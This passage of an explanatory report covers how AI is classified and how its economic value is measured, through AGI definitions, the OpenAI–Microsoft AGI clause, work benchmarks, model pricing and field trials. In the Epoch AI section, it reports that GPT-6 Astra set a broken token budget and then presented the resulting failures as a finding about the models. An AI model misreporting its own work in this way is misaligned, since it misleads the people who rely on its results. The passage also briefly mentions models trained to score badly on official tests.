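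The best approach is probably to keep the three technologies and add autonomy as a fifth dimension. Dividing autonomy into two levels, systems that only advise and systems that act, would give 72 types. The five-level scale that Toh and Jain use for access rules would give 180, too many for researchers to fill with data.

### Other ways to classify AI

Economists also classify AI by the work it does. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Many of these tasks combine several activities, so the researchers split them into simpler ones. For example, "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs" contains the simpler activity "select method". They then arranged the activities in a family tree with three main branches: acting on information ("think"), acting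 on physical objects ("do") and acting with other people or activities ("interact"). An activity can belong to more than one branch. Transferring information, for instance, is both thinking and interacting, so the researchers correct for double counting higher up the tree.

The tree lets researchers make predictions because specific activities inherit properties from more general ones. If AI is good at writing, for example, it can probably also write reports and emails. They can override this inference where it fails, as it might for deeply personal love letters. To see where people use AI now, Cai and colleagues mapped 13,275 software applications from an online directory and data on 20.8 million robots onto the tree.

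Some economists treat the amount of AI in an activity as a rough sign of how well AI can do it. But an activity may have few AI applications because nobody would pay for them or because a person has to take legal responsibility. Counting software applications by their primary activity also probably understates what general-purpose systems do, since a chatbot that people use for a hundred activities is counted once, the same as an app that only makes logos.

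The OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems in 2022, mainly to help policymakers compare their risks. It has five dimensions: the people and environment a system affects, its economic context, its data and input, the AI model, and the task and output. For the mammography reader, an official would record patients and radiologists as the people affected, healthcare as the sector, X-ray images as the input, a model trained on data, and recognition as the task. The framework describes one system more fully than Castellacci's typology does, but it doesn't separate new uses from established ones.

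Analysts also commonly divide the industry into layers, usually chips, data centres, models and applications, to study who depends on whom and where a few firms dominate. A company can operate in several layers, as Google does with its own chips, its Gemini models and the products built on them. Benthall and Clark study the last step, from a general model to a particular user's needs, and consider it the hardest.

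| Scheme | What it classifies | Question it helps to answer | Nearest thing to a measure of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castellacci's typology | Applications | What does this use of AI require, and what might it produce? | Whether the application is new to its market |
| Work-activity tree | Activities | What work can AI do? | When applications came out |
| OECD framework | Systems in their setting | Whom could the system affect, and how? | How mature the technology is |
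| Supply-chain layers | Firms and products | Who supplies whom? | Whether a firm makes models |

### The missing distance from the frontier

None of these schemes records how far a model is from the best of its day. Suppose a law firm drafts letters with the closed leader among the six test systems and then switches to the small distilled model. All four classifications would stay the same, because the application is still generative adoption for efficiency, the activity is still writing, the task and the people affected haven't changed, and the firm still buys from the application layer.

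Castellacci uses "frontier" for AI that an organisation builds itself and puts to a use new to its market. One documented case is a thermal imaging system that assesses the feet of people with diabetes, which no policy definition of frontier AI is meant to cover. A firm that trained the first adequate model for a small national language would also qualify, even if the model were years behind the leading models in general ability.

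The omission is partly deliberate. Mandl and colleagues, for example, wanted a framework "not tied to one model, vendor, or product generation" so that it would stay useful as products changed.

Researchers could still collect the missing information separately. For each application, they could record the model, its version and the date, then look up how many months earlier a model first reached the same score on a capability index. This would work for a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. It would be harder for a firm like KPMG, because a supplier can change the model behind an assistant without telling its customers, and some products send different requests to different models. A general index would mean little for the mammography reader, so researchers would have to compare that reader with the best system for reading mammograms.

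## Defining advanced AI by the work it can do or the money it earns

Some definitions measure an AI's capability in economic terms, such as the share of paid work it can do or the profit it can earn. They try to combine how strong a model is, which economists' typologies leave out, with whether anyone would pay for its work, which compute thresholds don't measure. Most are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely used term for AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of task.

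### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The comparison is with human workers, so a system that qualifies still does after a rival releases a better one. But the charter doesn't give a unit for measuring "most", and whether a system qualifies can depend on the unit used.

Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each. An AI that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual ones covers 40% of jobs but 67% of wages ($3.6 million out of $5.4 million). It is AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

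Measuring work by pay creates another problem, because AI can lower the price of the work it does well. If competition cut the price of office work by nine-tenths, that work would be worth $360,000 out of a new total of $2.16 million, or 17%. The same AI would then no longer do most economically valuable work, even though its abilities had not declined. A workable definition would have to value work at the wages of a particular year.

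In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, argues that the economic standard itself contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. For example, looking after an elderly parent at home is unpaid, but the same work in a nursing home earns a wage. This is a strong objection to using the charter's wording as a definition of intelligence, but it matters less for forecasting AI's effect on the labour market, where wages are part of the subject.

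### The $100 billion clause

For several years, the meaning of AGI also affected who could use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft, which first invested in 2019, had commercial rights that would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter.

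In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had set a profit threshold for AGI. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the charter's test, so the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

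The figure came from the maximum return the investors had negotiated, not from how capable an AI would have to be, so doubling that return would have doubled the profit required for AGI. The wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone might have had to forecast them. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

A new agreement in October 2025 added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have fewer consequences than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI (2025) didn't state which definition the panel would apply, and in February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition was unchanged.

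The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI independently. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time. The companies therefore used compute for the limit that had to apply before anyone knew what a project would produce.

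OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement again in April 2026. Under the terms announced by OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to Android Authority, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

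Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that at the launch Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". The terms of the contract did not depend on which of them was right.

### How benchmarks of paid work are built

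Testing the charter's definition requires comparing AI with people on a reasonable sample of paid work. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval for this purpose. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose the occupations. The company started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, among occupations that consist mostly of knowledge work, it chose those whose workers earn the most in total. This gave 44 occupations, with 30 tasks each. The tasks ask for finished products, such as a legal brief.

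Professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. That figure is now a year old, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials for Astra didn't include a GDPval score. The omission is odd because GDPval is OpenAI's own test of the kind of work in its definition of AGI.

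Epoch AI tested models more directly, on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average, and the work on every task would have needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

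In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models, including those two, met the employee standard. These results make it hard to argue that current models outperform people at most valuable work. But Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and it had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Scores on a benchmark that drops tasks once AI can do them will understate how much of the original work AI can do.

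The Remote Labor Index, from 2025, tests AI on 240 projects in 23 fields that clients had paid freelancers to complete. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post quotes results from the first round. The best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%) and GPT-5 on four (1.7%). About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. The scores are a useful record of 2025, but GPT-5 is several generations behind the current leaders, so they are poor evidence of what AI can do now.

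*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BusinessCaseBench, which instead draws on business school teaching cases. Its 615 questions come from 238 cases in eighteen disciplines. One task is to value a luxury carmaker at its stock market launch, and another is to decide whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who works badly with others. Each case comes with a solution written for instructors, which the researchers turned into a checklist. An AI judge marks each answer against the checklist, and three trained annotators checked a sample of the marking. Publishers restrict access to the cases, so the answers are less likely to be in the models' training data.

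With partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 81.6%. Newer models have since replaced all three. OpenAI's models gained about 23 percentage points in the two years from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4. If an answer has to satisfy every item on the checklist, the scores fall to 49.6%, 47.6% and 32.0%. The drop isn't surprising, because a model that meets each of five independent criteria 88% of the time will meet all five only 53% of the time (0.88⁵).

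It is unclear which score matters more. Patel and colleagues consider partial credit fairer for open-ended questions, since a good analysis can omit something the instructor mentioned. They also found that fewer than 7% of questions were too hard for all three models. But some omissions can make a valuation useless to a client, and a checklist with equal weights penalizes them no more than minor ones.

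METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI can complete, its time horizon, starts from estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. METR then tests the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, *h* is the AI's time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the AI succeeds half the time. If *b* were 1 (an invented value), a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. An employer who needed 80% reliability would therefore use it only for tasks of up to four hours.

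Time horizons are easy to convert into labour costs. At $75 an hour, 16 hours of work costs $1,200. But METR's tasks mostly involve software and are much tidier than most jobs, so the result may not apply to the work of an accountant or a nurse.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | What the score measures | Reported top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations with high total pay | Comparisons with an expert won or tied | 70.9%, GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
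| Epoch AI's own work | Regular staff tasks | Employee criteria met | 65%, October 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | Projects a client would accept | 2.5%, first round, 2025 |
| BusinessCaseBench | 238 business school cases | Checklist items met | 88.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| METR time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Task length at 50% success | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview |

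A model could score near 90% on one of these benchmarks and below 10% on another, so a definition that refers to "economically valuable work" has to specify the test and the passing score.

### From a score to an economic estimate

None of these scores is an amount of money. Wan and colleagues try to get closer to one with EconEvals, a set of tests based on the O*NET database of occupations. EconEvals can generate questions for all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, while GDPval covers fewer than 5% of them. For the occupations GDPval covers, EconEvals' questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval's own. The two rank models in a broadly similar order (average correlation 0.67), although GDPval's questions are better and also test agents and tool use.

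Wan and colleagues connect capability with value by estimating exposure, the share of a worker's time on a task that AI could save. A language model, acting as a worker, divides the task into steps. It estimates how long each step takes now and how much of that time a chatbot would save, then adds up the savings. The researchers repeat this three times and use the median.

Assessing a task step by step can change the estimate a lot. An earlier method, which compares each task with a general list of AI abilities, estimates that AI could save restaurant hosts 80–100% of the time they spend on taking reservations. The step-by-step method estimates 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can't update the waiting list or call customers. Under the step-by-step method, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations, compared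 with 69% under the earlier method. These estimates apply only to chatbots, so an agent with access to the booking system could save more.

A test result can become an economic estimate. Suppose a job pays $60,000 a year and consists of ten tasks that take equal time. If AI halves the time needed for five of them, it saves 25% of the worker's time, worth $15,000 a year at the worker's wage. This calculation can go wrong in at least three places.

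First, saving time on one task doesn't necessarily reduce the hours a job requires. A restaurant host who spends less time on reservations still has to stand at the door all evening, so the restaurant may save nothing. The saved time has value only if the worker can use it for something else or the employer can pay for fewer hours. Wan and colleagues state that exposure doesn't guarantee higher productivity or job losses.

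Checking the AI's work also takes time. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours at an hourly wage *w*, an AI attempt costs *a*, checking takes *c* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If a person has to redo every failed attempt from scratch, using AI saves money only when:

*a* + *wc* < *pwH*

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours at $80 an hour, and AI succeeds half the time. Using AI then saves an average of $400 in labor, before the costs of the attempt and checking. If an attempt costs $40 and checking takes two hours at the same wage, those costs total $200, so the firm saves $200 on average. If checking takes five hours, they total $440, and the firm loses $40 on average. This calculation understates the savings when a person can repair a failed attempt, and overstates them when the checker misses errors. A hurried checker could miss a failure like Astra's misreported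 experiment, which looked like a finding.

Finally, someone has to want to buy the AI's work at its price. People made little or no use of Anthropic's Claude for 79% of the 7,159 tasks on which Wan and colleagues estimate that AI could save at least a quarter of the time. If the worker in the example used AI for only one of the five suitable tasks, the saving would fall from $15,000 to $3,000. The gap between possible and actual use is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since people who don't use Claude for a task may use another company's product. Privacy rules and proprietary software can also prevent firms from using a capable model.

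Price is a particular problem for the strongest models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They think benchmark tasks shouldn't be chosen by share of GDP, as they are in GDPval, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored only 12% when the benchmark launched.

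Choosing fields this way makes sense for tracking the progress of leading models, but it relies on a forecast of where AI will be valuable. A high GDPx score would be weak evidence about most of the economy, and a high GDPval score would be weak evidence about whether firms need the most expensive model.

### Whether an economic measure could be a legal threshold

A legislator could in principle write a law that applies to any AI above a set score on a test of paid work, or above a set level of revenue or profit. The best argument for this is that some laws have economic aims. A law that makes AI companies report on job losses or contribute to retraining should cover systems that can replace workers, however much compute went into them. A work test could also cover the coding agent among the six test systems, because the test can measure the finished product with all its tools. Distilling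 a model or giving it more inference compute wouldn't exempt it from the law unless it also became worse at the work.

Regulators also use economic criteria. The EU considers how many business users a model has when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, and California uses a developer's revenue to decide which duties apply. User counts and revenue are easier to verify than a claim that a model outperforms humans.

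Profit or revenue from a model would be a poor trigger because the developer controls the price and much of the accounting. A company could give its model away to win customers. An open-weight model might save thousands of firms money while earning its developer almost nothing. A company could also earn billions from advertising in a chatbot that does little work for anyone.

Test scores avoid these problems, but they come too late for a law that requires precautions during training. They are also hard to keep stable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had held back changes to its general intelligence index to keep it stable through several major launches, but in September 2026 it decided that the frontier was moving too quickly to wait. It removed a science test that models had saturated, added two tests of realistic work and gave more weight to private questions, which are harder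 to game. This is good practice for an index that people use to compare products. But if a law had set its threshold at a score on that index, a model near the threshold could have crossed it without changing.

OpenAI designed GDPval and could choose whether to publish Astra's score. A legal threshold would need an independent body to run the test with paid human judges and secret tasks that it keeps replacing. Developers might still train a model to do badly on the official tasks while selling customers a better version.

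The larger problem for laws about severe harm is that a model's earning power may not show how dangerous it is. The protein-design model might do little of the economy's paid work but still help someone make a weapon. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework, and Fried reports that OpenAI slowed its release to add safety testing after determining that it could reach that level. Testing how well Astra drafts contracts would not have given OpenAI a reason for the delay.

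The Microsoft agreement suggests that an economic trigger is hard to maintain, even between two companies with good lawyers. Within three years, they moved from a profit figure to an expert panel and then to fixed dates. But a great deal of money depended on whether the trigger had been met, which gave both sides a reason to dispute it. A rough measure is more acceptable when a company that crosses the threshold only has to report how customers use its product and which jobs it affects.

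## Which kinds of AI system produce measured value

A benchmark of paid work can at best estimate what an AI could be worth to an employer. Economists also have field evidence: lists of what organisations use AI for, data on what they pay, and some studies of the results. How AI systems rank depends on the type of evidence. Systems that predict and score from structured data are the most common in lists of real uses, but software that creates text, images and other content appears to earn much more. Some of the best evidence of a benefit comes from studies of a system that only reads breast X-rays.

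### What organisations list

Castellacci sorted real uses of AI by technology in two inventories, the World Economic Forum's collection of company cases and the American government's register:

| Technology | 33 company cases | 1,140 US federal uses |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical (predicts, classifies, scores) | 57% | 46.6% |
| Perceptual (interprets images, sound, sensor data) | 18% | 16.5% |
| Generative (produces language, code, images) | 25% | 36.9% |

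The company column is weak evidence, because the cases are selected successes and each accounts for three percentage points. The federal register is much closer to a census, because agencies have to report the AI they use. But fewer than a third of its 3,611 records had enough information for Castellacci to classify them. The technology counts leave out AI agents, as well as records that agencies labelled "natural language processing". Many of the systems in those records presumably run on language models, so the true share of generative AI is probably higher.

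Analytical AI is furthest ahead in research. It accounts for 78% of the federal uses that Castellacci classed as a search for new knowledge, compared with 10% for generative AI.

Where the register records how an agency obtained its AI, 37% of applications came from a supplier, 36% were in-house projects, and the rest combined the two. Agencies built 52% of their analytical applications themselves, but only 15% of their perceptual ones.

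An inventory counts each use of AI equally, so a fraud detector that checks every benefit claim in the country counts the same as a chatbot that a dozen people tried.

### What buyers pay for

Cai and colleagues estimated how the 2024 market for AI software, about $140 billion worldwide, divides among the activities in their hierarchy of work. About 92% of the revenue came from software that acts on information. Software that creates information, such as image generators and writing assistants, earned 48% of the total, and software that transfers it earned 32%, though the categories overlap. Software for deciding, planning and analysing, which is closer to analytical AI, earned comparatively little.

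These figures come from a model, because most of the applications in the sample don't publish their revenue. Cai and colleagues estimated each application's share of the market as:

share = (saves × price × billing frequency) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all applications)

An application's saves are the number of times users of an online directory saved it. Suppose a writing assistant costs $20 a month and has 1,000 saves, while a forecasting tool costs $3,000 a year and has 50. The assistant gets a weight of 1,000 × 20 × 12 = 240,000 and the forecasting tool gets 50 × 3,000 × 1 = 150,000, regardless of what the two companies earn. This method favours products people find by browsing. It probably understates software companies sell through long negotiations, and it gives no weight to systems an organisation builds for its own use.

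In-house development may explain much of the gap between the inventories and the revenue estimates. If organisations build about half of their analytical systems themselves, as American agencies do, those systems cost money but produce no sales revenue. The 92% figure is also less informative than it looks, because nearly all software acts on information, including credit-scoring models as much as chatbots.

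Counts and revenue differ even more for robots, which Cai and colleagues treat as a separate market worth $46.1 billion. Floor-cleaning robots made up 76.7% of the 20.8 million robots installed in 2024. Surgical robots made up only about 0.03%, but at roughly $1.8 million each they accounted for about a quarter of the market's value. How much of that money pays for AI is debatable, because surgeons steer many of these machines by hand.

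### Revenue, profit and the user's gain

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of leading models, had together reached about $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, so the two companies were selling about $8.3 billion a month. When sales are growing quickly, annualised revenue is well above what customers paid over the previous twelve months.

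Other estimates measure what buyers spend. The analyst Azeem Azhar uses a model to estimate spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026, according to Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the American central bank, reported that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector employees outside farming gives about $280 billion.

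| Amount | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $140 billion, 2024 | World market for AI software, used by Cai and colleagues | Systems that organisations build for themselves |
| $100 billion a year, July 2026 | Recent sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, scaled up to a year | All other suppliers |
| $110 billion, year to June 2026 | Spending on generative AI outside China | Analytical and perceptual AI |
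| $280 billion, 2026 | Expected AI investment by private American firms | Consumers, governments and other countries |

The Atlanta Fed's total for the United States is more than twice Azhar's figure, although it covers only one country. The two figures cover different periods, and firms may have included equipment, staff and older kinds of AI. Some of the planned spending may never happen. The Atlanta Fed's total also doesn't show how much goes to each kind of system.

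Revenue measures what customers spend, which can differ from both the seller's profit and the customers' gain. Suppose the builder of the coding agent, one of the six test systems, sells $100 million of subscriptions. It pays $70 million to the developer of the model and $40 million for staff and other costs, so it loses $10 million. Customers gain $150 million if the agent saves them $250 million of labour, but lose $40 million if it saves them only $60 million. The builder's revenue is the same in both cases. Adding it to the model developer's revenue would count $70 million twice, giving $170 million when customers spent only $100 million.

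Revenue does not capture most of the value of a product that people use for free. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, cite survey research by Collis and Brynjolfsson that estimates the consumer surplus from chatbots such as ChatGPT at $97 billion. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Such estimates are rough because people may not know what a chatbot is worth to them, but the amount is large enough that omitting it would seriously understate the value of these systems.

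### Prices and switching in the market for models

Economists can study the market for language models in unusual detail because some of the trade passes through platforms with usable records. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two of these platforms, OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, processed over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. The Azure data cover individual firms' use of each model between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft, and a third has a post at Amazon, which also sells access to models.

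Models as good as the best of 2023 cost about a thousandth as much by the end of 2025, an estimate that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of their paper. The average price that buyers paid per token hardly changed, however, because they moved to better models. The median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, according to the journal version's figures as quoted by asator in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. In the working paper, GPT-4, released in 2023, has a score of 0.24.

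Most use was still of models well below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues ranked tokens by the score of the model that processed them, and on both OpenRouter and Azure, even the token at the 90th percentile went to a model much weaker than the best available. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while much weaker ones dominated translation and role-play. The researchers conclude that for many uses, the extra ability of a frontier model doesn't appear to justify its price. The most expensive tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth.

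Benthall and Clark expect that once a firm has specified exactly what an application must do and how to test it, a simpler and faster model can often replace the large one. They offer no field data, but these results partly support their argument. It seems plausible for translation, though programmers were still paying for models near the frontier.

The leading model changed often, typically after only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. Individual firms switched much less often. In any given month, more than half of them used only one model, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their requests to one. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly took demand from older Sonnet models and hardly affected other companies' products. Market share therefore reflects habit and switching costs as well as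 model quality.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of use, which is the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. Their preferred estimate is slightly above one. If it were 1.1, a 10% price cut would increase use by about 12% and spending by about 1%. But the estimate compares sellers of the same model, so some of the extra use comes from customers who switch between sellers. For the market as a whole, the response is probably weaker in the short run, and a general price cut could reduce total revenue even though it would make users better off.

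OpenRouter isn't typical of the economy. Its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent tokens. If other firms do less programming, they may rely on frontier models even less. But neither platform's data covers subscriptions to products like ChatGPT, where a customer may get a leading model without choosing it.

### Open-weight models' share of use and revenue

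Nagle and Yue studied the same marketplace from May to September 2025 and compared open-weight models with closed ones. The open models processed 20.7% of the tokens but earned only 4.2% of the revenue, because their average price was about 16% of the closed models' price. If *x* is the open models' share of tokens and *p* is their price relative to closed models, their share of revenue is approximately:

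*xp* ÷ (*xp* + 1 − *x*) = (0.207 × 0.157) ÷ (0.207 × 0.157 + 0.793) ≈ 3.9%

Competition explains much of the price gap. Any company with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Sixteen companies did so with DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

The reason so many customers paid the higher price is less clear. Weighted by use, the open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions. They were also catching up faster, taking an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed score on that test in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks a year later.

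Nagle and Yue looked for customers who had used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. If all of them had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Nagle and Yue extrapolated this to the whole market and estimated a saving of about $24.8 billion in 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

This figure probably overstates waste. It assumes that two models with the same benchmark score are equally useful, but Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they couldn't observe other things customers may care about, such as trust in the supplier, the cost of switching, or a reluctance to use foreign models. A bank that pays extra for a supplier it can hold to a contract isn't necessarily wasting money. The extrapolation also starts from a platform with just under 1% of the market.

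The token shares may since have reversed. In the blog post *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz reports a later snapshot in which open-weight models processed 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be assigned to either group. This is a single snapshot of one platform. If the relative price had stayed at 16%, open-weight models would have earned 26% of the revenue by the formula above. They would therefore be ahead if value were measured by tokens but behind if it were measured by revenue.

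### A randomised trial of mammography screening

Unlike token counts or spending, a randomised trial can show whether AI made anyone better off, because chance decides who gets the AI and the groups should otherwise be similar. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports such a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, which compared radiologists who used AI with the standard practice of two radiologists without it.

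Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without AI, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, called interval cancers because doctors diagnose them between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In these results, screening found about 74 of every 100 cancers in the standard group and missed 26. An AI group of the same size would have 12% fewer interval cancers, or about 23. If those are 19.5% of the group's cancers, the total is about 118, of which screening found 95. So AI led to about 21 more cancers found at screening but only 3 fewer between screenings.

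Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and finding them early may save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The detection rates don't show how many cancers were of each kind.

Interim results had also shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer. This reduction is easier to value in money than earlier detection, but a health service would still have to subtract the price of the system and the cost of any extra treatment. Even so, the trial is much better evidence of a benefit than sales figures would be. It tested a specialised perceptual system, the least common technology in both of Castellacci's inventories.

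### Coding activity and finished software

Programming is the largest use of language models on OpenRouter and the one where researchers can most easily count output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

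A team that went from 100 units of coding activity to 280, and from 100 releases to 130, would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release. One possible reason is that someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test the product, and faster programming doesn't speed up any of that. Another is that developers may be putting more into each release. The download figures are some evidence against this second explanation, since better software should attract more users. But people have limited time for new software, and the figures don't include programs that companies write for their own staff.

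*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that the extra code wasn't obviously bad. But developers can also produce more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so the amount of useful work may have grown much less than the number of pull requests.

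The measured gain therefore depends heavily on which outcome researchers choose. The effect is large for coding activity, which is close to what the AI does, and smaller for releases, which are closer to what customers want. Neither study measures revenue or the time the software saves its users, which would be closer still to what customers want.

### Firms that build AI and firms that buy it

Economists who study whole firms face a different problem because successful firms are more likely to use AI in the first place. Castellacci's literature review describes AI users as mostly large, young and already digitalised. If such firms were 10% more productive than others both before and after adopting AI, a simple comparison would wrongly credit AI with the difference.

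Calvino and Fontanelli (2026), whose work Castellacci summarises, separated firms that develop AI from firms that buy it. Both groups had higher productivity, but after controls for selection, the advantage remained only for the developers.

Firms that can build their own AI already have specialist staff and good data, and statistical controls rarely capture these advantages completely, so the evidence does not show that every firm should build its own. "Building" also covers much more than training a large language model, so a bank that develops its own credit-scoring system belongs in the same group as an AI company.

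Hoffreumon and colleagues (2024) found in a European sample that buying and building AI complement each other, so firms that buy it also tend to build it. If a study classifies each firm as either a buyer or a builder, its estimate of the gains from building may include gains that came from doing both.

In Danish data, Pulito and colleagues (2026) found that firms with many science-trained employees were more likely to use "core AI", whereas firms with many graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. Comparing the returns to the two technologies would therefore partly mean comparing two kinds of firm. Only four of the 44 studies that Castellacci reviewed compare types of AI, and only one, by Aghion and colleagues (2025), estimates separate effects for different uses.

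*Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a 2026 review of the available data, adds that some datasets reflect investors' beliefs about what a firm is doing rather than what it actually does. Two careful studies can reach different conclusions just because they used different data.

### Profits and national productivity

The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. This share is a crude measure of whether companies' heavy spending on AI is producing value. It ignores the size of the effect, so it would stay at 37% even if every one of those companies doubled its gains. It also relies on managers' estimates of how much profit came from AI, which are hard to make when prices, staff and products are changing at the same time.

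Profit can also stay flat because customers get the benefit. Suppose ten translation agencies each use AI to cut their annual costs by $1 million, and competition makes them pass all the savings on through lower prices. Their profits don't rise, but their customers save $10 million a year.

Evidence on whole economies is weaker still. Wan and colleagues report that several studies of workers and firms find meaningful productivity gains, a few find none, and national statistics show little gain. Forecasts vary far more than these findings. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of about 0.9–1.6% to GDP over a decade, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks growth of 10–20% a year is possible.

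One explanation for the muted national figures is that most industries still lack good products built on the models. Demirer and colleagues write in the journal version of their study that such applications "remain in their infancy, except for a few industries", as quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*. If that is right, today's productivity estimates measure an early stage of adoption and may be a poor guide to what the same models could do with better applications. It would also help explain why programming, which has many such products, dominates the use of models on OpenRouter.

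### The missing record of which model people used

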